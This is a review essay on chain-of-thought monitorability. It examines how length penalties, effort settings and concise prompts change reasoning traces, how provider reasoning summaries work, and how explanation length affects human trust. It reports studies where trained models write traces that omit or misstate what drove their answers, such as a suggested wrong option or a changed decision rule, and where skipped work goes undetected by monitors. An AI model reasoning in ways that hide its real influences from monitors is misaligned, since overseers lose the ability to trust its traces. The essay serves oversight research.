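A model uses its reasoning trace to work out its answer, so shortening the trace can change the answer, whereas shortening a summary doesn't change the document it describes. When overseers see a short trace, the model may have reasoned less, or it may have reasoned just as much and written less of it down.

Developers shorten reasoning traces mainly to save time and money. A single answer can take tens of thousands of tokens. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) note in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that tokens often add little once the model has effectively chosen its answer.

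### Prompts, effort settings and penalties

The simplest way to shorten reasoning is to put a token limit in the prompt, but the number may have little effect. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens on graduate-level science questions. The median reasoning trace grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens across that range, and just 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit. The prompt still made traces 12–17% shorter than without it, perhaps because it also asked the model to be concise.

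Developers instead train some models to follow an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's version lets the model decide when and how much to think for each request.

The third method is a length penalty during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. The simplest penalised reward is

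*R* = *c* − *λL*,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens in the trace, and *λ* is the charge per token. Suppose two traces reach the right answer to a medical question. One takes 400 tokens. The other takes 1,000 and mentions that a colleague's opinion tipped the decision. With *λ* = 0.0001, their rewards are 0.96 and 0.90, so training favours the shorter trace. The remark about the colleague costs tokens and earns nothing, as with the penalty on activation descriptions.

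Other reward rules would treat the same pair differently. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three of them. ThinkPrune cuts off any attempt that passes a fixed limit and puts no pressure on the rest. L1 names a target length in the prompt and penalises a miss in either direction. The group length penalty compares each attempt with others at the same problem. With invented settings, the two correct traces would earn:

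| Rule | 400 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per token (*λ* = 0.0001) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ThinkPrune (limit of 2,000) | 1 | 1 |
| L1 (target of 1,000, charge of 0.0001) | 0.94 | 1 |
| Group length penalty (weight of 0.2) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

ThinkPrune is indifferent here and L1 prefers the longer trace, so a side effect of one rule needn't appear under another.

### Safety, hallucination and other languages

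Developers usually judge these methods by accuracy and tokens saved. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, checked three other properties. Their main safety test has 400 harmful and harmless prompts, and a model scores by refusing the first kind and answering the second. For hallucination resistance, the model has to recognise that a text doesn't contain the answer to a question. The multilingual test uses exam questions in 29 languages. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

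| Method | Safety | Hallucination resistance | Multilingual accuracy | Tokens on safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 682 |
| L1 | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 553 |
| "Be concise." in the prompt | 63.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip (removes tokens) | 65.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 500 |
| Alignment-aware training | 65.0% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 648 |

Safety fell with every method. With 400 prompts, a drop of three to six points could be due to chance, but L1's ten-point drop probably isn't.

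The last column makes it hard to attribute the drop in safety to shorter output. Asking the model to be concise made its output longer on this test, and safety still fell. TokenSkip produced the shortest output and had the smallest drop in safety. On another 8-billion-parameter model, a method that averages the weights of different models cut output from 1,378 tokens to 224, and the safety score rose from 71.5% to 75.2%.

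Hallucination results were worse for small models. After L1 training, one model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised unanswerable questions 35% of the time, down from 51%, and its output shrank by about two thirds. This resembles Giskard's finding about brief answers. A second model of that size, trained with Thinkless, fell from 53% to 36% even though its output on the test grew from 487 tokens to 691. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the losses depend strongly on how developers shorten the reasoning, and don't come from length alone. Retraining changes the same weights that produce a model's safety behaviour, so it could disrupt that behaviour even on prompts where the output gets no shorter.

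### More shortcuts

In early 2026, researchers looked for a wider range of side effects in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. They trained it on maths problems with a reward that fell as length increased, but only when the answer was correct. Accuracy on a maths competition held up, but the model took more shortcuts on other tasks.

One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one mistake. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked paragraph by paragraph. It went back to checking each word when prompted to work step by step.

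In another task, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. After the penalty, it often stopped before copying out the rest. Performance recovered fully when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed an edit, so the model seemed to be skipping only the mechanical copying. This is a mild failure, but a second model reading the trace could not detect the decision to stop early, and an overseer would have had to check the code to find it.

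The penalised model also refused requests about fraud and deception without explaining why more often, though its overall refusal rate barely changed. On 100 real chat prompts, a judge model found no clear change in confident falsehoods, confusion or tone. The researchers found no critically bad side effect, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a rare one, and they tested only small models.

### Stopping sooner

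A low-effort trace might be a third as long as a high-effort one and reach an equally good answer. To test whether the model reasons more efficiently in such cases, Carlon and colleagues compared runs of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at the same length. They noted where a low- or medium-effort run finished, cut the high-effort run on the same question at that point, and recorded the answer the model favoured there.

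The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. But at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from runs that had already finished. Where neither run had finished, the differences were smaller, and some favored high effort. High-effort runs could also reach a higher final accuracy if allowed to finish. The low setting mostly made the models stop and commit to an answer sooner, rather than express the same reasoning in fewer words.

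Qwen3-14B did a little better when told to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer. It scored 63.5% at 512 tokens with the instruction and 59.7% without it. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but the instruction still gave a 2.7-point advantage when neither run had finished. By 2,048 tokens the benefit was uncertain.

When the models stopped reasoning early and answered incorrectly, they often put most of their probability on the wrong option, so an overseer couldn't rely on low confidence as a warning.

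### Why longer traces are easier to monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models become easier to monitor as they think for longer. *Monitorability* here means how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict something about the monitored model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations covering 24 settings.

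The score, called *g-mean²*, multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. In intervention tests, which add something like a hint to the prompt, the score is also adjusted for answers the hint didn't cause. OpenAI shows the improvement with longer reasoning in a chart but doesn't summarize it as a single number.

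A small model at high reasoning effort can nearly match a large model at low effort in capability while being easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

Raising the effort setting changes both the length of a trace and its contents, so we can't tell from the trend which one helps the monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why some omissions do no harm. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the working. Writing out such steps would make the trace longer but no more useful.

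Lewis-Lim and colleagues separated length from content better. They trained three small models with the three reward rules and gave a monitor only the traces. In one test, the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear. Qwen3-4B's traces became about 70% shorter at the tightest L1 target, yet the monitor detected the user's influence just as well as before. Even the shortest traces began by describing the user's views and relating the answer to them, which takes only a sentence.

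In the other test, a sentence added to a medical question named a wrong option, saying, for instance, that most colleagues believed it was correct. At the tightest target, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop was more closely related to how far training had shortened a model's traces from their original length (a correlation of 0.68 across all settings) than to their absolute length. Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces at the tightest target than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A model that used to write 3,000 tokens may leave out a lot in an 800-token trace, even though 800 tokens may be enough for a model that always wrote briefly.

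Contrary to the usual worry, the early-2026 work on Qwen3-4B found that as the penalty shortened the model's reasoning, the model became more likely to acknowledge that a hint had determined its answer. The penalised model acknowledged hints more often even when the researchers compared traces of the same length, so shorter traces can't explain the whole increase. The researchers found no convincing explanation for it.

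Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded reasoning traces for containing information about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in a model that had lost some of it through compressed reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help largely because the extra text gives the model more chances to mention what the monitor is looking for.

### Less reasoning, or less of it written down

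For prompts and effort settings, the evidence mostly supports the first explanation, that the model reasons less. The gpt-oss models, for example, stopped sooner. Qwen3-4B also reasoned less on the spelling check after length-penalty training. It missed more errors, which should not have happened if it had silently checked every word.

Heavy penalties can also produce the second. In the medical test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked at responses that gave the suggested wrong answer. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's trace had ignored the suggestion in 6% of these responses before training and 40% after training with the tightest target. Some of those answers may have been ordinary mistakes. But in the published example, the suggestion did influence the model trained to reason more briefly, and its trace gave only a clinical argument for the answer.

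Qwen3-4B more often kept the colleagues' suggestion but presented it as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument. The share of traces that did this rose from 11% to 37%. This is closer to replacement than omission, and it may be worse for an overseer, who sees the suggestion but has no reason to think it determined the answer.

Training can also make a trace misleading without removing anything from it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how much a trace helps other models predict the original model's answers to similar questions. If accuracy without the trace is *a*₀ and accuracy with it is *a*₁, the gain is

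(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

For example, a rise from 60% to 75% is 15 of the 40 available points, a gain of 37.5%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Changes in the gain correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with changes in length (0.46). In one setting, Qwen3-8B's traces became 65% shorter and the gain rose.

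Predicting diabetes from patient records was the worst case. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose, but its traces still described glucose as the main factor. An overseer who believed the traces would wrongly expect the model to follow a simple glucose rule, and a longer explanation of that rule wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

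Unwritten reasoning may matter more in larger and newer models. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, find that the length of task that models can complete with no written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to base models that predict text better and to some changes in architecture. Neither cause is a length limit, but a model that can do more without writing loses less performance when a penalty discourages it from writing. The training experiments described here used models of at most 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller, so they may understate how much reasoning a frontier model would leave out of a shortened trace.

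## Reasoning summaries shown to users

Unlike shortening a model's reasoning, summarising it can't change the answer, because the model never receives the summary. But a summary can change what an overseer believes about the answer, and with most leading commercial models, the overseer can't check the summary against the full reasoning.

### How providers produce and display summaries

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it let users read the model's reasoning itself. It switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. In its guide *Extended thinking*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers to contact their account team if they wanted the full text from those models.

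Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting now returns the raw trace. A different model from the one doing the reasoning writes the summary, and the user can start reading it as it arrives. Anthropic says that summarising prevents misuse, so saving the reader time isn't the main purpose, though the summary is still shorter than the trace.

The other two large providers have similar systems. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* was written for GPT-5.5, and Google's *Gemini thinking* covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, so details may differ for their newest models. The table describes what developers receive through each company's API, which connects their software to the model.

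| Provider | Is there a summary by default? | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not on Claude 5 and later models; yes on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | Summary, nothing, or brief progress updates |
| OpenAI | No | Concise or detailed, depending on the model |
| Google | No | On or off |

What users see depends on the product. In the Claude app, at least for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic put the summary above the answer, in a "Thinking" section that users had to click to open. Google suggests that developers display summaries in their own apps.

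Summaries are sometimes missing even when a developer has asked for them. Google warns that a summary may be empty if the model did little reasoning or the reasoning involved content such as images. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, apparently a member of the company's staff wrote that o3, an older model, is expected to omit summaries under some conditions, particularly when it has access to tools. That is unfortunate for oversight, because a model with tools can take actions as well as produce text. The same person added that OpenAI had improved the system for GPT-5.

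Reasoning summaries are not always short. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers in six words, but the summary is about 75 words long. It covers how straightforward the question is, whether to add a hint of Parisian charm, and a decision to avoid "extra fluff". It is written in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake it for the reasoning trace itself.

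Developers pay for the whole reasoning trace, however much of it they see, so OpenAI and Google report how many tokens of reasoning the model produced. An overseer who sees a count of 5,000 tokens beside a 100-word summary at least knows that much is missing. In Grice's terms, giving the count with the summary is closer to opting out of a maxim than to quietly violating it. But she can't tell from the count whether the missing text was arithmetic or a serious doubt.

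### Whether summaries match the reasoning

The providers say little about how accurate their summaries are. Anthropic's guide says that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but not whether a doubt or an abandoned approach counts as a key idea. Google's guide for Firebase, a platform for building apps, calls the company's summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". OpenAI's guide makes no claim about accuracy, and none of the three guides gives an error rate.

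Google advises developers to use reasoning summaries to understand failures, and its Firebase guide describes them as "the model's detailed reasoning". A developer could reasonably conclude that if a summary doesn't mention an approach, the model never tried it.

The contents of the summaries may also change without the reader noticing. According to AWS's guide, the summariser's prompt is subject to change. A new prompt that made the summariser mention fewer doubts would mislead readers in the same way as the hidden word cap on coding reports.

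There appears to be no reliable count of what reasoning summaries lose, although checking them against the traces should be simple. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a summary that turned a hedged recollection into a definite value, but its hand-checked cases were ones a model had flagged as suspicious, so they can't show how often this happens.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) prints a trace from DeepSeek R1, an open model, evaluating an integral, next to a summary by GPT-4o mini. In the trace, the model uses a shortcut, questions whether it is always valid, and works through a proof. It also carries out the rest of the calculation line by line. The summary presents the shortcut as fact and replaces most of the calculation with "after performing the necessary calculations". The summary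 isn't misleading about the outcome, since the answer was right and the model had resolved its doubt, but an overseer couldn't use it to check the calculation.

A related comparison suggests that the information lost in summaries could matter. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open models misleading hints, then compared their reasoning traces with their final answers. When a trace acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer omitted it more than half the time, and over 90% of the time for two of the models. In about 12% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it. A summary could restore much of what the answer leaves out, but only if the summariser includes the hint.

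The formula for silence shows how much an overseer's estimate depends on the share of acknowledgements the summariser keeps. Suppose hints influence one answer in five, and the full trace acknowledges 88% of those influences, roughly the rate in that study. After reading a full trace that mentions no hint, an overseer should put the chance of an influence at about 3%. After reading a summary that mentions no hint, she should put it at about 5% if the summariser keeps 90% of the acknowledgements, and about 12% if it keeps half. Nobody has published the share that summarisers actually keep.

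No one has yet measured how much content is lost when reasoning traces are summarised, although several experiments have measured the effect on readers. Researchers could measure the loss with open models, whose traces are public, by summarising traces that contain known doubts and influences and counting how many appear in the summaries.

### An experiment with three displays

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people in the United States each worked on ten logic problems of the kind used in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had a chat window beside the problems and had to consult the AI at least once per problem. The researchers chose problems on which the AI models scored five out of ten, but didn't tell the participants this.

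One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw a summary of the reasoning and the answer. The third saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. After each problem, participants rated their confidence that their own response was correct. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten problems they had solved.

The results did not support either of Fernandes and colleagues' predictions, which were that either form of reasoning would help people solve more problems and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of how well they had done.

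| Average result | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| AUC | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

All three groups were badly calibrated, with average Brier scores worse than the 0.25 anyone gets by always answering 50%. Discrimination was only slightly better than guessing and did not differ significantly between displays.

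The group with full traces overestimated its score the most because its members solved fewer problems, not because the traces made them more confident. They guessed that they had solved about 7.9, the same as the group with only answers, but they had solved 0.7 fewer than that group, apparently without noticing.

The experiment can't establish that full traces are worse than summaries, because the two came from different models. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the first two groups, but its traces aren't public, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, for the third. Although both models scored five on these problems, their mistakes may have been different, or their arguments for them more or less convincing.

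A second difference is the button, which Fernandes and colleagues argue should have helped because it gave people a chance to think before seeing the AI's answer. If so, the experiment understates the harm from full traces. But people could skip the button and answer from the trace alone, and a long trace that considers several options may be easy to misread.

The comparison between the first two groups is much cleaner, because both used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. Adding a summary raised trust by 0.22 points, a small but statistically significant effect. It made no detectable difference to the number of problems solved (a gap of 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way), so a large benefit or harm is unlikely. Overestimation rose by 0.22 problems, which could easily be chance.

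Even this comparison has a minor flaw. After each problem, people who saw summaries had to rate how useful the reasoning was and whether it matched the answer, while the answer-only group did not. The extra questions may have affected how people felt about the AI, and they probably explain part of why the summary group took 59 minutes on average instead of 43.

The summaries therefore made people trust the AI more without improving their scores, but that isn't the same as overreliance. The experiment measured trust with a general questionnaire at the end. If the summaries had persuaded people to adopt many more of the AI's wrong answers, their scores should have fallen unless they also adopted more right ones. The experiment also asked people to solve problems, whereas an overseer usually has to decide whether the AI has solved one.

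Participants' accounts suggest that people use the same text in different ways. In the summary group, 28% relied mainly on the AI for answers, while 29% worked out their own answer and then compared it with the AI's. In the group given full traces, 35% relied mainly on the AI and 21% compared answers. About one in ten people given full traces found them a burden, and one asked the model to "summarize it to be shorter". The groups also differed in model and layout, so these figures don't show that length caused these differences.

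Fernandes and colleagues also examined why people overestimated themselves. Participants rated both displays of reasoning as more interesting and exciting than a bare answer, and those who gave higher ratings tended to overestimate themselves more. Once the analysis included these ratings, trust no longer significantly predicted overestimation. The researchers suggest that people mistook the ease of reading a fluent explanation for their own understanding. But participants gave the ratings after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed the experience more.

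People who said they carefully planned and checked their thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others. An organisation choosing overseers probably shouldn't rely on candidates' own reports of how careful they are.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

Palod and colleagues set a task closer to oversight. They showed 125 people with a high school education eight problems each in maths, physics or chemistry, taken from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Most participants couldn't solve the problems but knew enough to follow an explanation. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. They had to say whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement.

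There were five displays, with 25 people assigned to each. Besides the answer alone, the researchers tested:

- the full trace from DeepSeek R1, which had produced the answers
- a summary of that trace in fewer than 250 words
- an explanation of why the answer was correct, written afterwards by another model in up to 250 words
- paired arguments, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not

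The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answers. The third column of figures is the first minus the second, and measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The last column is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call *false trust*. Someone accepting answers at random would average 50% on this measure.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust |
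|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Paired arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that summaries and full traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as paired arguments did. They nevertheless conclude that only paired arguments really help with this, and that traces and explanations persuade people without informing them. Compared with people shown the answer alone, those shown summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Those shown full traces accepted many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, so they distinguished between the two as well as people shown paired arguments did.

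The explanation in favour of the answer fits the conclusion best. It raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, giving it the highest rate of overreliance in the experiment.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of roughly 7 points. Paired arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with the answer alone, which is about one standard error. Judgements by the same person also tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger. The increase in acceptance of right answers with a full trace, nearly 15 points, is less likely to be due to chance.

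### Why arguments on both sides might help

There is still good reason to expect paired arguments to work. A model told to explain why an answer is correct will produce an argument even if the answer is wrong. The existence of the argument is therefore no evidence that the answer is correct, and the reader has to find any flaw without help. A trace summary has a similar problem because it follows the reasoning that led to the answer, which tends to make the answer look like the natural conclusion.

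It is harder for a model to argue against an answer when the answer is right. The AI had evaluated the integral correctly, and the model arguing against it wrote that someone might mishandle the substitution, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong. It didn't identify any mistake the AI had made. If the AI had forgotten the factor, the model could have pointed to that error. A reader who can't do the integral may still notice whether the argument identifies a specific error or only lists possible ones.

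Paired arguments only help if the critic is good enough to find real errors and the reader can recognise them. A critic that always sounds equally convincing would make people more suspicious of everything. In this experiment, people with paired arguments accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people with no explanation. Their apparent advantage came from choosing better which answers to accept, which is encouraging, though the sample is too small to be sure of it.

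The paired arguments could total 500 words, twice the limit for the summary or the one-sided explanation, so their benefit could come from the extra length, the opposing argument or both. A fair test for a short display would give each side 125 words. If the opposing argument produces the benefit, a 250-word display might help overseers more if half of it covered what could be wrong than if all of it explained the model's reasoning.

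Asking people which display they find helpful would be a poor way to choose one. Participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 64% for summaries and 56.5% for traces. But a different model had written that explanation afterwards, without access to the AI's reasoning.

People's helpfulness ratings for summaries were closely linked to whether they accepted the answer, but not to whether they judged it correctly. They accepted the answer 77% of the time when they found the summary helpful and 25% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct 57% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second. Some people may have rated a summary as helpful because they already believed the answer.

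Familiarity with the problem may also affect accuracy. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, 52% of judgements were correct with a summary and 64% with paired arguments. Among those who couldn't solve it at all, 57% were correct with either display. These subgroups are small, but overseers often have partial knowledge of a problem, so the first result deserves a larger study.

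### What happens when a doubt disappears

None of these experiments varied whether a summary kept the model's doubts. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, came closer by changing a single sentence. They showed 68 people six factual questions each, with an AI's answer and its step-by-step rationale. Some rationales ended with a statement of confidence, such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with a statement of doubt, such as "I am not fully sure about my thinking process", and the rest with neither.

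| Average result | Doubt | No sentence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 84% | 91% | 96% |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.97 | 4.14 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 5.59 | 5.96 |

Acceptance rose by 7 points when a summary omitted a doubt (first column to second) and by 12 points when it replaced a doubt with certainty (first column to third), as in the summary that turned a hedged recollection into a definite value. Each percentage is based on about 136 decisions, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain, but both effects on trust were statistically significant.

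Half of the rationales also contained a deliberate error. People accepted the answer 86% of the time after a flawed rationale and 94% after a sound one, so they paid attention to the content. One flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still ended with the correct answer, that Miami isn't on the West Coast. Rejecting that answer because of the error would have been a mistake, so lower acceptance wasn't always better in this study.

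Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale appeared with the answer, after a delay, or only when people clicked a button. This made no significant difference, though with 22 or 23 people per group the study could have missed a modest one. Several participants asked for a summary first, with the option of opening the full version. Current commercial APIs provide a summary but not the full version.

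The researchers assigned the expressions of doubt without regard to whether the rationale was sound, so the doubts gave participants no useful information and removing them did not reduce accuracy. In a real trace, a doubt may be a verbal habit or a sign that the model is about to make a mistake. A summariser that removed only the uninformative doubts would justifiably make readers more confident, but one that removed doubts indiscriminately would lead readers to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

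## Explanation length and users' confidence

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So even if short explanations can hide exceptions, showing overseers longer ones may not help them judge the AI's answers.

### Three models and 301 readers

The experiments used models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, from high school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions, usually in a word or two.

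The researchers also recorded each model's confidence in its answers. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true".

Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They never saw the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read whatever explanation the model wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations that combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths:

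- long, with no instruction about length (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model)
- short, with an instruction to use as few words as possible (24 to 34 words)
- the answer and the statement of certainty alone, with no reasons (9 words)

No participant saw the same question twice, so none could compare a long explanation with a short one for the same answer.

### What the models' confidence showed and people's didn't

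Each cell in this table gives the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUC (higher is better). The last column shows the results for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
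| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With default explanations, people did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence.

The choice of questions may exaggerate that overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so the experiment had more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who judged it by its usual performance would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUC, because adding the same amount to every confidence rating wouldn't change it.

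### Longer explanations and higher confidence

People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after bare answers. Steyvers and colleagues show the averages only in a chart, but they report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For long and short explanations, the data were 25 times as likely if confidence differed as if it didn't. For short explanations and bare answers, they were over 100 times as likely. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size.

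The extra text did not help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. The data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

Two features of the design made it harder for the reasons to help. The researchers assigned the statements of certainty without regard to whether the answer was right. Those statements strongly affected users' confidence, so they added noise that pushed every AUC towards 0.5. The model also had to write reasons to fit the assigned certainty. One explanation, meant to sound unsure of the correct answer about the carts, ended by stating that a different option was correct.

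Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and they kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the AI's answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about readers who can't check an explanation, but weaker evidence about those who can.

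### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if low-confidence answers always came with "I am not sure" and high-confidence ones with "I am sure". From their existing data, they kept only the ratings in which the randomly assigned wording happened to match the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the table shows.

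The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data, so the results in the table are somewhat optimistic. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, both still better than with default explanations.

About two thirds of the explanations in this analysis were short or gave no reasons, so shorter text might have produced part of the improvement by lowering people's confidence. But a third experiment, with 81 people, makes the wording a more likely cause. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, with no length limit, and matching the wording improved both scores by similar amounts.

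A model can state how certain it is in about four words, so a tight length limit leaves room for this. In these experiments, readers could judge whether to believe an answer better from those few words than from a hundred words of reasons, provided the words reflected the model's actual confidence. Stating certainty did not help participants find the right answer. An overseer who reads "I am not sure" benefits only if she can look the answer up or pass the question to someone who can.

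### Length as a cue of competence

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used their length to judge whether the AI was right. Their data can't establish this, because the longer explanations also contained more reasons. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, avoided that problem by adding words without adding information.

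Researchers padded ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They repeated each review's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the multiple-choice ratings in words, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then gave 458 people who had reviewed for the conference either the original or the padded version of one review, along with the paper it assessed.

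The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. On five-point scales, they scored 0.83 points higher for covering everything a review should and 0.25 points higher for understanding the paper. The result for understanding is more telling because repeating a summary doesn't show any further understanding. The effect on overall quality was 0.58 points among ordinary reviewers and 0.39 among the more senior people who oversee reviews, but there were only 124 senior people, so seniority may not have made a real difference.

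This is the best evidence that length alone can make a text look more competent, even to experts. But people, not AI, wrote the reviews, and the participants rated the reviews' quality rather than deciding whether a claim was true.

Real detail can also be persuasive. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people that varied how many facts, statistics and citations an AI's reply contained. More detail roughly doubled the odds that people would switch sides on a claim. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, and the share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80% after people read its replies. Being easier to persuade helped in this case, but it would have been a drawback if the AI had often been wrong.

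Some studies find no link between length and belief. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much users' confidence changed, though length varied along with other features of the answers. Ratings by medical experts are inconsistent. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* reports much higher accuracy ratings for longer answers about hip replacement, while *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* found no relationship between accuracy ratings and word count. Two models in the hip replacement study averaged only 62 and 78 words per answer, while the averages in the lumbar fusion study ranged from 294 to 462. Extra words may have added needed content to the hip replacement answers but little to the lumbar fusion answers.

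The usual length of AI explanations may itself result from this bias. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preference for detailed answers teaches models to write overly convincing explanations. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared answers in several languages, human raters slightly favoured the longer of two answers.

### Explanations and sources

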